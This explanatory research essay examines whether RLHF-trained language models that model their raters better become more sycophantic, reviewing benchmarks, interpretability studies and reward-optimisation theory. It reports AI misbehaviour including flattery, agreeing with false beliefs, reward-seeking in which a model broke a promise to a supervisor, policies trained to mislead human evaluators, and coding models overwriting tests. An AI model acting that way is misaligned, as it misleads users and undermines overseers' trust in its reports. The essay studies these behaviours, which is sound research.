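# Does a better model of the rater make a policy more sycophantic?

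## The question and the terms it needs

In a language model, sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that follows what a person believes or wants to hear, beyond what the evidence and the request warrant. Chatbots from several companies show it. A common explanation is that companies train their models by rewarding responses that people rate highly, and people do not always give the highest rating to the truest response. A model can therefore earn approval by working out what the rater already believes and repeating it, as well as by being right. The question is whether a model that understands its rater better becomes more sycophantic as a result.

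Suppose a father tells a chatbot that sugar makes children hyperactive, and asks whether he should keep cake off the table at his daughter's party. He will rate the answer thumbs up or thumbs down. His belief is false, and is one of 266 misconceptions that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) compiled in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* to test assistants and the people who rate them. The chatbot can correct him and explain why so many parents think otherwise, or it can agree and suggest fruit. If he likes to hear that he was right, agreeing gets the better rating. The chatbot might agree even if it can tell that the belief is false. Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, gave 76% of the misconceptions on the list a less than 1% chance of being true.

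### How ratings train a model

The *policy* is the model being trained to respond to prompts. The *rater* judges its responses and may be a paid annotator, a user or a piece of software. An automated rater is called a *grader*. Some graders are language models instructed to score an answer, and others are scripts that check whether a program passes its tests.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of training a model on people's ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a separate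 network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number predicting how much a rater would like the response. Finally, the policy, which was the fine-tuned GPT-3, answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.

The reward model's training rule shows where sycophancy could get in. Take a prompt *x*, a response *a* that the rater preferred and a response *b* that the rater passed over. Training adjusts the scores *r* to make this quantity small:

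−log σ( *r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between two scores is the log odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. If the difference is 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either response, and if it is 1, the rater picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. Truth affects the scores only so far as raters prefer it. The scores also depend on the prompt, which includes the father's opinion about sugar. If raters have tended to prefer answers that fit the opinion in the prompt, the reward model can learn that pattern and pass it on to the policy.

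Developers also combine rewards from several sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like the response. The weight given to each reward affects what the policy learns.

### The user and the rater

The *user* is the person who wrote the prompt. In the sugar case he is also the rater, as happens in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company judged that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with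 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier case, a dataset collected at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked and chose the better of two replies at each turn, so a person whose message revealed a belief also judged the answer to it.

InstructGPT, by contrast, mostly relied on contractors to judge answers to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a contractor could misread what the customer had wanted. A contractor who reads the father's message may well know that the sugar story is false, in which case agreeing with him lowers the policy's reward. But using a separate rater does not rule out sycophancy. During training, the project put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness, and a contractor might reward a pleasant answer on the father's behalf. The contractor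 might also share his belief.

Scoring well with an automated grader can mean failing the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a transcript, chosen for its clarity, in which the user asks for an odd number but metadata in the prompt shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model does what the grader rewards instead of what the user asked, which nobody would call flattery. A policy that can tell what the father believes gains by agreeing with him only if he is the rater, or if the rater shares his belief or takes his side.

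### What a policy can know about its rater

A *model of the rater* is the information a policy has inferred about the rater's beliefs, preferences and ability to check responses. This model, if one exists, is part of the policy, whereas the reward model is a separate network that developers build and can inspect. Here, a policy "knows" something about a rater if it carries that information in a form that can affect its responses. There are three kinds of such information.

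**What the rater believes** is often stated outright in the prompt. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, a user asks for an analysis of a famous poem and names the wrong poet. Assistants that could correctly attribute "Song" to John Donne when asked who wrote it would discuss it as Sylvia Plath's if the user did. Beliefs can also show in the user's phrasing or in what a chatbot has stored from earlier conversations.

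**What the rater rewards** can have nothing to do with anyone's opinion about the world. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took a copy of OpenAI's o3 model from late in a training run and trained it further on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task over honesty, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. It broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% of the time after the second. For a copy from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. *Reward-seeking* is the degree to which a policy's behavior changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and in this run it grew with training. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the numbers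 do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

**What the rater can check.** Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with links that led nowhere. A policy gains approval from such raters by supplying links, whether or not they work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied the same weakness in programming. In a pilot, people judged a program by running an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a policy for passing the two simplest tests in a standard collection. After training, human evaluators approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, while the share of correct programs barely rose. The faulty programs passed the tests evaluators wrote and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

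Automated graders have blind spots too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a result in which a weak judge model, marking science answers against a list of criteria, wrongly gave credit 19.8% of the time and wrongly withheld it 4.4% of the time. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) collects tricks from earlier work, including coding models overwriting the tests they are supposed to pass.

Such results do not always show that the policy has a model of the rater. The policy could have produced the approval figures from Wen and colleagues without representing its evaluators at all. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so a style of programming that gets past simple tests will become more common even if the policy has no information about who runs them. Similarly, in the sugar case, a policy could learn to agree with any sentence that begins "I think" without representing anything else about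 raters.

A more complete model of the rater also need not make a policy agree more. Suppose a rater believes the sugar story, has instructions to reward corrections that cite a source, and has no time to open the sources. If the policy's model of the rater includes only the belief, agreeing has the highest expected rating. If the model also includes the instructions, correcting the error has a higher expected rating. If it includes the lack of time as well, the policy can correct the error and make up the citation, which is dishonest but not sycophantic.

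### Where the worry came from

The researcher Ajeya Cotra popularized the worry in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog. Cotra asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, based only on interviews and work trials. The applicants include Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and Schemers, who have plans of their own. The child represents the people who train a powerful model, and the hiring process represents the training.

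A Sycophant model in this sense pursues only human approval, which is dangerous because humans sometimes approve of bad behavior that looks good. Cotra's example is a financial adviser that puts its customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look impressive. Sycophancy in this sense is broader than agreeing with a stated belief, though that is its most common form. Cotra also gave the optimists' reply that if people reward honest answers wherever they can check them, training may most easily produce a model that answers honestly everywhere, including where people are confused or mistaken. In a talk, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra described a model that has inferred that hired workers are probably comparing its answers, has some sense of how they think an AI should act, and uses this to raise its reward.

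*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, gave the worry a more exact form. It describes an imaginary vault where an AI guards a diamond and the human owners see only what a camera shows. The owners use cases labeled by people to train a "reporter" to answer questions about what is happening. Training might produce a *direct translator*, which puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which answers with what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that all is well.

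As long as labelers make no mistakes, both reporters give the same answers in training, so the data do not favor honesty. When a labeler does make a mistake, the data favor the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the translator does not. For example, a labeler who thinks that sugar makes children hyperactive will mark the true answer as wrong. The human simulator is, in effect, a model of the rater used to answer questions, and the more accurate it is, the more of the rater's errors it copies. Christiano and colleagues meant the simulator as a counterexample, a way training could go wrong, and did not estimate how likely it was.

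The emphasis on grading continues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), which attributes current models' misbehavior mainly to how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

### The argument in four premises

Taken apart, the case for expecting a better model of the rater to bring more sycophancy looks like this:

1. Raters reward agreement beyond its merit. There is a positive *reward gap*, meaning that the average reward for agreeing with a false belief is higher than the average reward for correcting it.
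2. The policy can infer what its raters believe.
3. Training leads the policy to use that inference to earn reward.
4. So a policy that infers beliefs better will be more sycophantic, if its knowledge of the subject and the incentives stay fixed.

Each step can fail separately. Raters may prefer correction, at least when it comes with a good explanation. A policy may carry information about a user's beliefs that never affects its answers. Even if the first three premises hold, better inference adds little when the user has stated the belief plainly, since a weak model can read that as well as a strong one. The condition in the last premise also rarely holds outside an experiment. A model that is better at reading people usually also knows more about sugar and can write a more persuasive correction, and its developers may have changed the rewards since the previous version.

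A rival view is that sycophancy comes from a *poor* model of what people want. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, propose that models wrongly assume users want reassurance when many want information. If that is right, a model with a more accurate picture of the father would infer that he wants to know about the cake, and would tell him. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that approval has much to do with sycophancy. On their account, a model gives too much weight to claims in its prompt, whether or not they come from the user.

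The rival view and the four premises are partly about different things, since Cheng and colleagues are concerned with what the user wants and the premises with what the rater rewards. A father may sincerely want the truth about sugar and still click thumbs down when he gets it. A policy that modeled both his wishes and his ratings better would then become more truthful if its training had taught it to follow his wishes, and more sycophantic if it had taught it to follow his ratings.

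## Telling sycophancy from warranted agreement

Suppose the father also tells the chatbot that his daughter is allergic to peanuts and that he would rather serve fruit anyway. The chatbot should believe him about the allergy and follow his preference. A policy that understood him better would do more of this, so it would agree with him more often without being more sycophantic. To test whether better inference increases sycophancy, researchers need a measure that excludes agreement justified by the user's knowledge, preferences or evidence.

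### Changing an answer under pushback

A common test for sycophancy is to object to a model's answer and check whether the model changes it. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to mathematical and medical questions, using objections of four strengths: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and an invented citation. It called a change from right to wrong *regressive* sycophancy and a change from wrong to right *progressive* sycophancy. Across three models, 58.19% of cases counted as sycophantic (43.52 percentage points progressive and 14.66 regressive). In about three quarters of the sycophantic cases, then, the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

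*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts only regressive changes, which excludes corrections but still judges the model by the outcome. A model may drop a wrong answer by luck, just because someone contradicted it, or reasonably drop a right one after reading a mistaken but credible reference. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a change by the support the model had at the time. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests responses to unsupported suggestions and to evidence separately. In one condition, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In two others, the model gets real evidence, presented either as a reference note or as the user's view. A good model resists the unsupported suggestion and follows the evidence, whoever supplies it. Sinha, in *SycoBench-600*, likewise measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions while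 resisting wrong ones.

A stubborn model looks honest if a test measures only how often it adopts the user's suggestions. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer that the user suggested 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a source described as reliable made the same suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right.

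Counting changed answers also misses sycophancy that doesn't change the answer. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) reran the strongest SycEval objection on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna. With Gemini 3.8 Flash marking the answers, the test flagged 40 exchanges. The team's judge model, which read each exchange as a whole, cleared 20 of them. The researchers checked these 20 by hand and found nine valid corrections and eleven cases where Luna had held firm but the grader marked it down for its wording. The judge also flagged 37 exchanges that the test had passed, where Luna reached the right conclusion but flattered the user, hedged or accepted a false premise. The test's count also depended heavily on the grader, rising from 40 to 93 when GPT-4o marked the same answers.

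### Matching a biography

Perez and colleagues wrote an influential group of sycophancy tests in 2022. *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) describes them as prompts in which a user gives their background and views, then asks a question about politics, philosophy or language research. The political set combines 17 topics with 58 identities. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views.

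Many political questions have no agreed answer, so sycophancy on them can't be detected by checking for errors. A single answer that matches the user's view is weak evidence of sycophancy, because a model that favors a position will agree with every user who also favors it. Evidence is stronger if the model's answer shifts toward the user's views when the same question is asked with a conservative's biography and then a liberal's. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) calls this mirroring *perspective sycophancy* and measures it separately from agreement. Some shift is legitimate, though, because a person's values are relevant to questions such as which party would suit them.

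### Comparing with human advice

People asking for advice rarely state a belief that a researcher can check. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the image people want to have of themselves. It measures three behaviors: *validation* of the user's feelings or perspective, *indirectness* in place of clear guidance, and *framing*, or accepting the user's premises without question. Each score is the model's rate of that behavior minus the human rate on the same prompts.

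On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. The models were indirect in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people. The models accepted the user's framing in 88% of replies, compared with 60% for people.

The comparison depends on people being a good standard, and some of the human replies are top-voted comments from a Reddit forum where strangers judge each other's behavior. Cheng and colleagues call this a pragmatic baseline and leave open what the ideal would be. Pulipaka and colleagues tested ELEPHANT's scorers on 50 pairs of replies, written with the same warm opening and the same reasoning. One reply in each pair reached the conclusion that the facts supported, and the other endorsed the user regardless. The validation scorer flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones. The framing scorer did better,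 flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones, but in a second experiment it flagged at least 70% of sound replies in every style the team tried. These are raw rates, before subtracting a human baseline. They suggest that a high validation score measures how warm a model is, but not how much of that warmth is undeserved.

A test that counts warmth as sycophancy could also reward coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues scored the two separately and found that telling Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy failures from 64.4% of conversations to 7.4%. The same instruction raised its failures to respond properly to what users had shared about themselves from 5.5% to 41.8%.

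ELEPHANT's fourth measure, *moral* sycophancy, does not use the human baseline. ELEPHANT took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the person posting, and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other side. An adviser with consistent values should support only one party, whatever those values are. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of pairs. Some of these answers may be reasonable given what the model was told, because each narrator can leave out damaging facts, but so high a rate is hard to explain by a model's moral views alone.

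### How far an opinion should move a model

A user's opinion is itself evidence if the user tends to be right. Take a yes-or-no question where a model gives "yes" a 20% chance before hearing from the user. The user says yes. Suppose this user is right 70% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and gives no reasons. The user is then 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to say yes when that is the right answer as when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio:

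- Odds before the opinion: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- Odds after the opinion: 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, a probability of about 37%

If the model instead moves to 60%, the opinion justifies 17 points of the increase and the other 23 are excess. In log odds, where equal steps represent equal amounts of evidence, the model has moved by 1.79, of which 0.85 is justified and 0.94 is excess.

Counting changed answers would misjudge similar cases in both directions. A model that started at 40% should move to 61% on hearing the same opinion, so its switch from no to yes would be warranted. A model that went from 20% to 49% would still answer no, even though it moved 12 points too far. In the sugar example, a model that gives the story a 1% chance should rise only to 2.3% on hearing from a father who is right 70% of the time. Even that is too high, because the model already has the information that many parents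 believe the story, and one more believer adds little evidence.

In practice nobody knows how reliable a given user is. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the user with a third person. A model gives a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. The difference between the last two, in log odds, measures how much of the shift depends on the opinion being the user's. With GPT-4o mini, the third person's opinion raised the log odds by 0.32, and making it the user's added only 0.08. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the third person's opinion lowered them slightly, and making it the user's added 0.62. The two models' total shifts were not far apart, but most of GPT-4o mini's would have occurred with a third person's opinion too.

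This comparison cannot show whether the model should have moved toward the stranger's view. In the worked example, if an equally reliable stranger had moved the model to 50%, more than half of the excess would come from general credulity and the rest would be specific to the user.

Atwell and colleagues also measure how far a model departs from its own Bayesian update. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely some piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these numbers they calculate what the model should believe after seeing the evidence, and compare it with what the model reports when the user has also given an opinion. Sycophancy usually increased the error of models that had overreacted to the evidence, but it reduced the error of models that had underreacted, because it happened to move their estimates in the right direction. The method doesn't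 need an answer key, so it can be used on moral questions. However, the calculation leaves out the user's opinion, so even the justified move from 20% to 37% would count as an error.

The *Pander Score*, from Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measures deference in ordinary prose. The researchers took 349 claims and generated 32 prompts about each, ranging from skeptical to credulous. Judge models then estimated how much confidence in the claim each prompt and each response expressed. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

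log odds of the response = α + β × log odds of the prompt

Here α is the model's position when the user seems neutral, and β is how far the model's position shifts with the user's view. The score is the average β times 100. Among flagship models in August 2026, scores ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. At a score of 28, a model that gives a claim a 5% chance when the user is neutral gives it about 9% when the user sounds 90% sure. Every model deferred more when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Claude Fable 5 scored 19 on these tasks and GLM-5.2 scored 70, which would raise the same 5% to about 20%.

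A score of zero is ideal only if the user's opinion carries no new information. Botas and colleagues therefore chose questions about the wider world, where a user is unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks, and removed prompts that supplied such evidence. They acknowledge that a model too rigid to respond to good evidence could also score well.

### Grading whether agreement was appropriate

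*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. Its grader is a language model that first classifies the user's claim as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or a personal experience that nobody else can verify. The grader then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags it if it fails to challenge a claim that it should have challenged. If the father says that the party exhausted him, the chatbot can sympathize without being flagged, but it should not agree that the sugar was to blame.

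The grader matched the majority of three human labelers on 275 of 299 responses and experts on 92.9% of 99 further cases. The team used it to grade preference data and found only a weak preference for validation, which was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

To test models, the team built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages written for 953 invented users. The messages cover facts, morals, the user's self-image, the user's work and the nature of AI. They apply seven kinds of pressure, including flattery, hostility and appeals to authority, and vary in their stakes and in how open the user is to disagreement. Every model receives the same message after the same fixed context, so a researcher can test whether knowing more about a user increases sycophancy by adding a profile of the user and keeping everything else the same. Adding a profile increased inappropriate agreement.

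SycoDrift, though, uses only claims that are invalid, contested or unverifiable, so it cannot show whether a model with a user's profile also becomes better at agreeing with users who are right. A model that challenged everyone would never trigger the flag. The labels for kinds of pressure are also imprecise. Two automated judges both detected the intended kind in 75.7% of a sample but agreed that it was the main one in only 23.3%.

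### Several behaviors under one name

These measures often give different results about which models are sycophantic. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in SycEval and the least in ELEPHANT. The two studies tested different versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which weakens this evidence. But *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between the tests in another benchmark, Syco-bench, which separately measures behaviors such as taking the user's side and accepting delusions. Of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts differed over what counts as sycophancy, especially when a model flatters the person through tone or softened criticism.

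Studies of model internals suggest that some of these behaviors are separate. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For each behavior, they took the average difference in a model's internal activity between responses that showed it and responses that did not. This difference is a direction that should strengthen the behavior when added to the model's activity.

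In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and warranted agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer. Strengthening or weakening one behavior changed the others very little, and smaller models showed a similar pattern. A developer could therefore train a model to stop agreeing falsely without making it flatter users less.

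Despite this result, removing false agreement may also reduce useful agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues used arithmetic and simple facts that the model already got right, so it never had to change its answer to agree with a true claim. Shapira and colleagues studied cases where agreeing with a true claim did require a model to change its answer. When they removed 1,000 weights that supported false agreement from two small open models, the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. The researchers found no consistent sign that excessive praise for a user's work or excessive emotional validation relied on the same mechanism.

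Sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions seem to share a mechanism in some models but not in others. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers called probes to recognize sycophancy from a model's internal activity. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a sycophantic response above a non-sycophantic one, so guessing scores 0.5. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on factual cases scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of probe scored 0.91 on facts but only 0.61 on opinions. The directions in internal activity that correspond to the two behaviors were closely aligned in Gemma, with a similarity of 0.84, and slightly opposed in Llama, at −0.11. The researchers warn that remaining differences between their two sets of conversations may explain part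 of the separation.

### Which kinds require inferring a belief

The argument that a better model of the rater brings more sycophancy applies only where the policy needs information about the person. The behaviors differ widely in how much they need:

| Behavior | What the policy needs to pick up |
|---|---|
| General praise, such as calling any question brilliant | Nothing about the person |
| Emotional validation | How the person feels, or just that they want advice |
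| Backing down when asked "Are you sure?" | That the person has doubts |
| Agreeing with a stated claim or premise | The claim, which is in the prompt |
| Siding with whoever describes a conflict | Which party is writing |
| Matching views that the person has not stated | A belief inferred from identity, wording or past conversations |

General praise can earn approval from nearly everyone, so a policy can learn to give it without distinguishing between raters. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update could have arisen this way. Being better at inferring a rater's beliefs would matter only if it helped the policy tailor its praise to the person, such as by admiring the part of an essay that its author is proudest of.

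A model may agree with a user's claim without expecting approval. Shapira and colleagues told four models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private factual grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that the models chose answers to please whoever would see them. Approval could still be the original cause, because training on ratings could have created a habit of deferring to users that persists even when they won't see the answer.

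Better inference can change behavior most when the user has not stated the belief, as when the father asks whether to serve cake but never mentions sugar.

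## When knowing the rater's belief pays

Economists have studied a human version of this problem. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why employees tell their managers what the managers already think, even when the managers want accurate reports. A manager can judge a report only against her own opinion, so an employee who can guess that opinion earns more by moving his report toward it.

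### A worker judged against the manager's opinion

A manager needs to estimate a number, such as the value of a project. She has a rough estimate of her own and hires a worker to find a better one. He can investigate and get a noisy reading of the true value, which gets less noisy the harder he works. The manager wants to reward effort. But *Why Yes Men*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, explains that if nobody will ever learn the true value, she can only pay him according to how close his report comes to her own estimate.

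This works while the worker knows nothing about her estimate. To him, it is the true value plus an error he cannot predict, so the report most likely to land near it is his honest best guess at the true value, and working harder improves that guess. The scheme breaks down if he also picks up a signal of her opinion, perhaps from a remark in a meeting. He is then paid most for reporting his best guess at *her estimate*, which usually differs from his best guess at the true value.

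Some invented figures show how the two numbers separate. After his research, the worker thinks the project is worth 100, with an error variance of 4. The manager's estimate has an error variance of 12. The worker then hears something that suggests her estimate is 120. Her opinion is evidence about the project, so an honest worker should move toward it a little. With independent, normally distributed errors, the results are:

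| What the worker can tell about the manager's estimate | Honest estimate of the value | Report that pays best |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| It is about 120, with an error variance of 16 | 102.5 | 110 |
| It is exactly 120 | 105 | 120 |

The pay scheme and the worker's knowledge of the project are the same in every row. Only his reading of the manager improves, and his excess movement toward her opinion grows from 0 to 7.5 to 15. The fourth premise therefore holds in this setting, where a better model of the person giving the reward produces more unwarranted agreement.

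Prendergast showed that the incentive to conform tends to centralize decisions, and that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed in reply that a suitably designed contract makes the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. Conformity therefore depends on how the manager uses her opinion to set the reward, as well as on what the worker knows of that opinion.

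Overcoming Bias also objects that real managers don't behave as the model implies they should. A manager in Prendergast's position should hide her opinion until the report is in, because revealing it early removes the worker's reason to investigate. Real managers surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that they do this to display dominance, or because their own superiors will judge them by whether their staff agree with them. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) found that a manager may gain by concealing information even when the worker's reward depends on the true value, because a worker who has her information may do less of his own research.

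A rater who grades answers by comparing them with their own belief is in the same position as Prendergast's manager. If the father rates this way, he also makes a mistake that manager should avoid, because he reveals his opinion by typing it into the prompt.

The comparison between the worker and the policy is weaker, because the worker thinks about his pay, while a policy may not represent ratings at all. Training makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not the policy represents ratings, and a separate piece of theory describes by how much.

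### What optimization does to agreement

Itai Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard RLHF objective. For each prompt *x*, the trained policy π should maximize

average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base)

Here π_base is the policy before this stage of training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β is the optimization pressure. A larger β means a smaller penalty for moving away from π_base.

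The best policy has an exact form. It takes the base policy's probability for each response *y* and multiplies it by a weight that grows exponentially with the reward:

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) × exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

*Z* is the average weight over the base policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals (1/β) log *Z* − (1/β) KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

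Now let *A* be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The rate of agreement after training is the average of *A* × exp(β*r*) over the base policy's responses, divided by *Z*. Subtracting the rate before training, and using the fact that *Z* is itself the average of exp(β*r*), gives

change in agreement = [average of *A* exp(β*r*) − (average of *A*) × (average of exp(β*r*))] / *Z* = Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

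Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights. Optimization only changes how often the policy gives responses it could already give, so any bias toward agreement has to come from the reward.

The covariance splits into parts that are easier to interpret. If the base policy agrees with probability *p*, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of its agreeing and correcting responses, then

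change in agreement = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

When β is small, exp(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, and the change is approximately β × *p*(1 − *p*) × the reward gap. So under weak optimization, the sign of the reward gap determines whether the policy becomes more or less sycophantic on that prompt.

The average reward gap can wrongly predict the effect of training when optimization is strong, because exponential weights favor the highest-scoring responses. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% are excellent and score 5. The average correction scores 0.5, so the gap favors agreement. Training increases agreement at β = 0.2, but at β = 1 the excellent corrections get so much weight that training increases correction instead. Strong optimization can also increase agreement when the average gap favors correction, if a few agreeing responses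 score far higher than anything else the policy produces.

#### A policy that is already sure

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the base policy agrees half the time and shrinks to zero as the policy approaches always agreeing or always correcting. If agreeing with the father scores 1 point more than correcting him and β = 1, training raises an agreement rate of 30% to 54%, but raises a rate of 1% to only 2.7%.

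Itai Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification effectively disappears when a base policy is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user says. This is right for moderate pressure, but under the formula, high pressure can still cause large changes. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by *m*₁/*m*₀, so with β = 10 the policy that started at 1% would end above 99%. Only a policy that never agrees is safe at any pressure. Knowledge of the subject still slows the drift, which is one reason the fourth premise has to hold that knowledge fixed.

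### How comparisons create the reward gap

In a reward model's training data, only *mixed pairs*, where one response agrees and the other corrects, give direct information about whether agreement is worth more than correction. If the raters' preferences fit the scoring rule exactly, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting equals the average log odds that raters choose the agreeing response in a mixed pair. If raters choose it 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

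Because the average is over log odds, the gap can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often than not. For example, raters might choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs, but only 2% of the time in the remaining tenth, where it is very bad, perhaps because it endorses something dangerous. They would then choose agreement in about 54% of mixed pairs overall, yet the gap would be slightly negative. A developer who only counts how often agreement wins could therefore get the direction of training wrong.

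Real preferences may not fit the scoring rule. Itai Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which the average log odds favor agreement by 0.32 while the fitted reward favors correction by 0.07. They prove that the rater's bias still determines the sign of the gap if the bias is large compared with the reward model's error on mixed pairs.

The bias is toward whatever the user in each prompt believes, so it can favor opposite answers for a believer and a skeptic. A dataset with equal numbers of parents on each side of the sugar question would not cancel it out.

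If the bias comes mainly from raters who share the user's belief, rather than from raters who side with the user out of kindness, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. The researchers conjecture that this produces more sycophantic policies than using separate raters, but they do not test it.

### Reward gaps in public reward models

Itai Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are, using trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but says they are not sure. In others, the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to correct it. They scored the responses with three public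 reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

The reward favored correction on most prompts, but agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40%. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?" The reward could still favor agreement overall if the score gaps were large enough on the prompts where agreeing responses scored higher.

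The measurement also does not separate agreement from style. The instruction to support the user may have made responses warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts contained no real misconception, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

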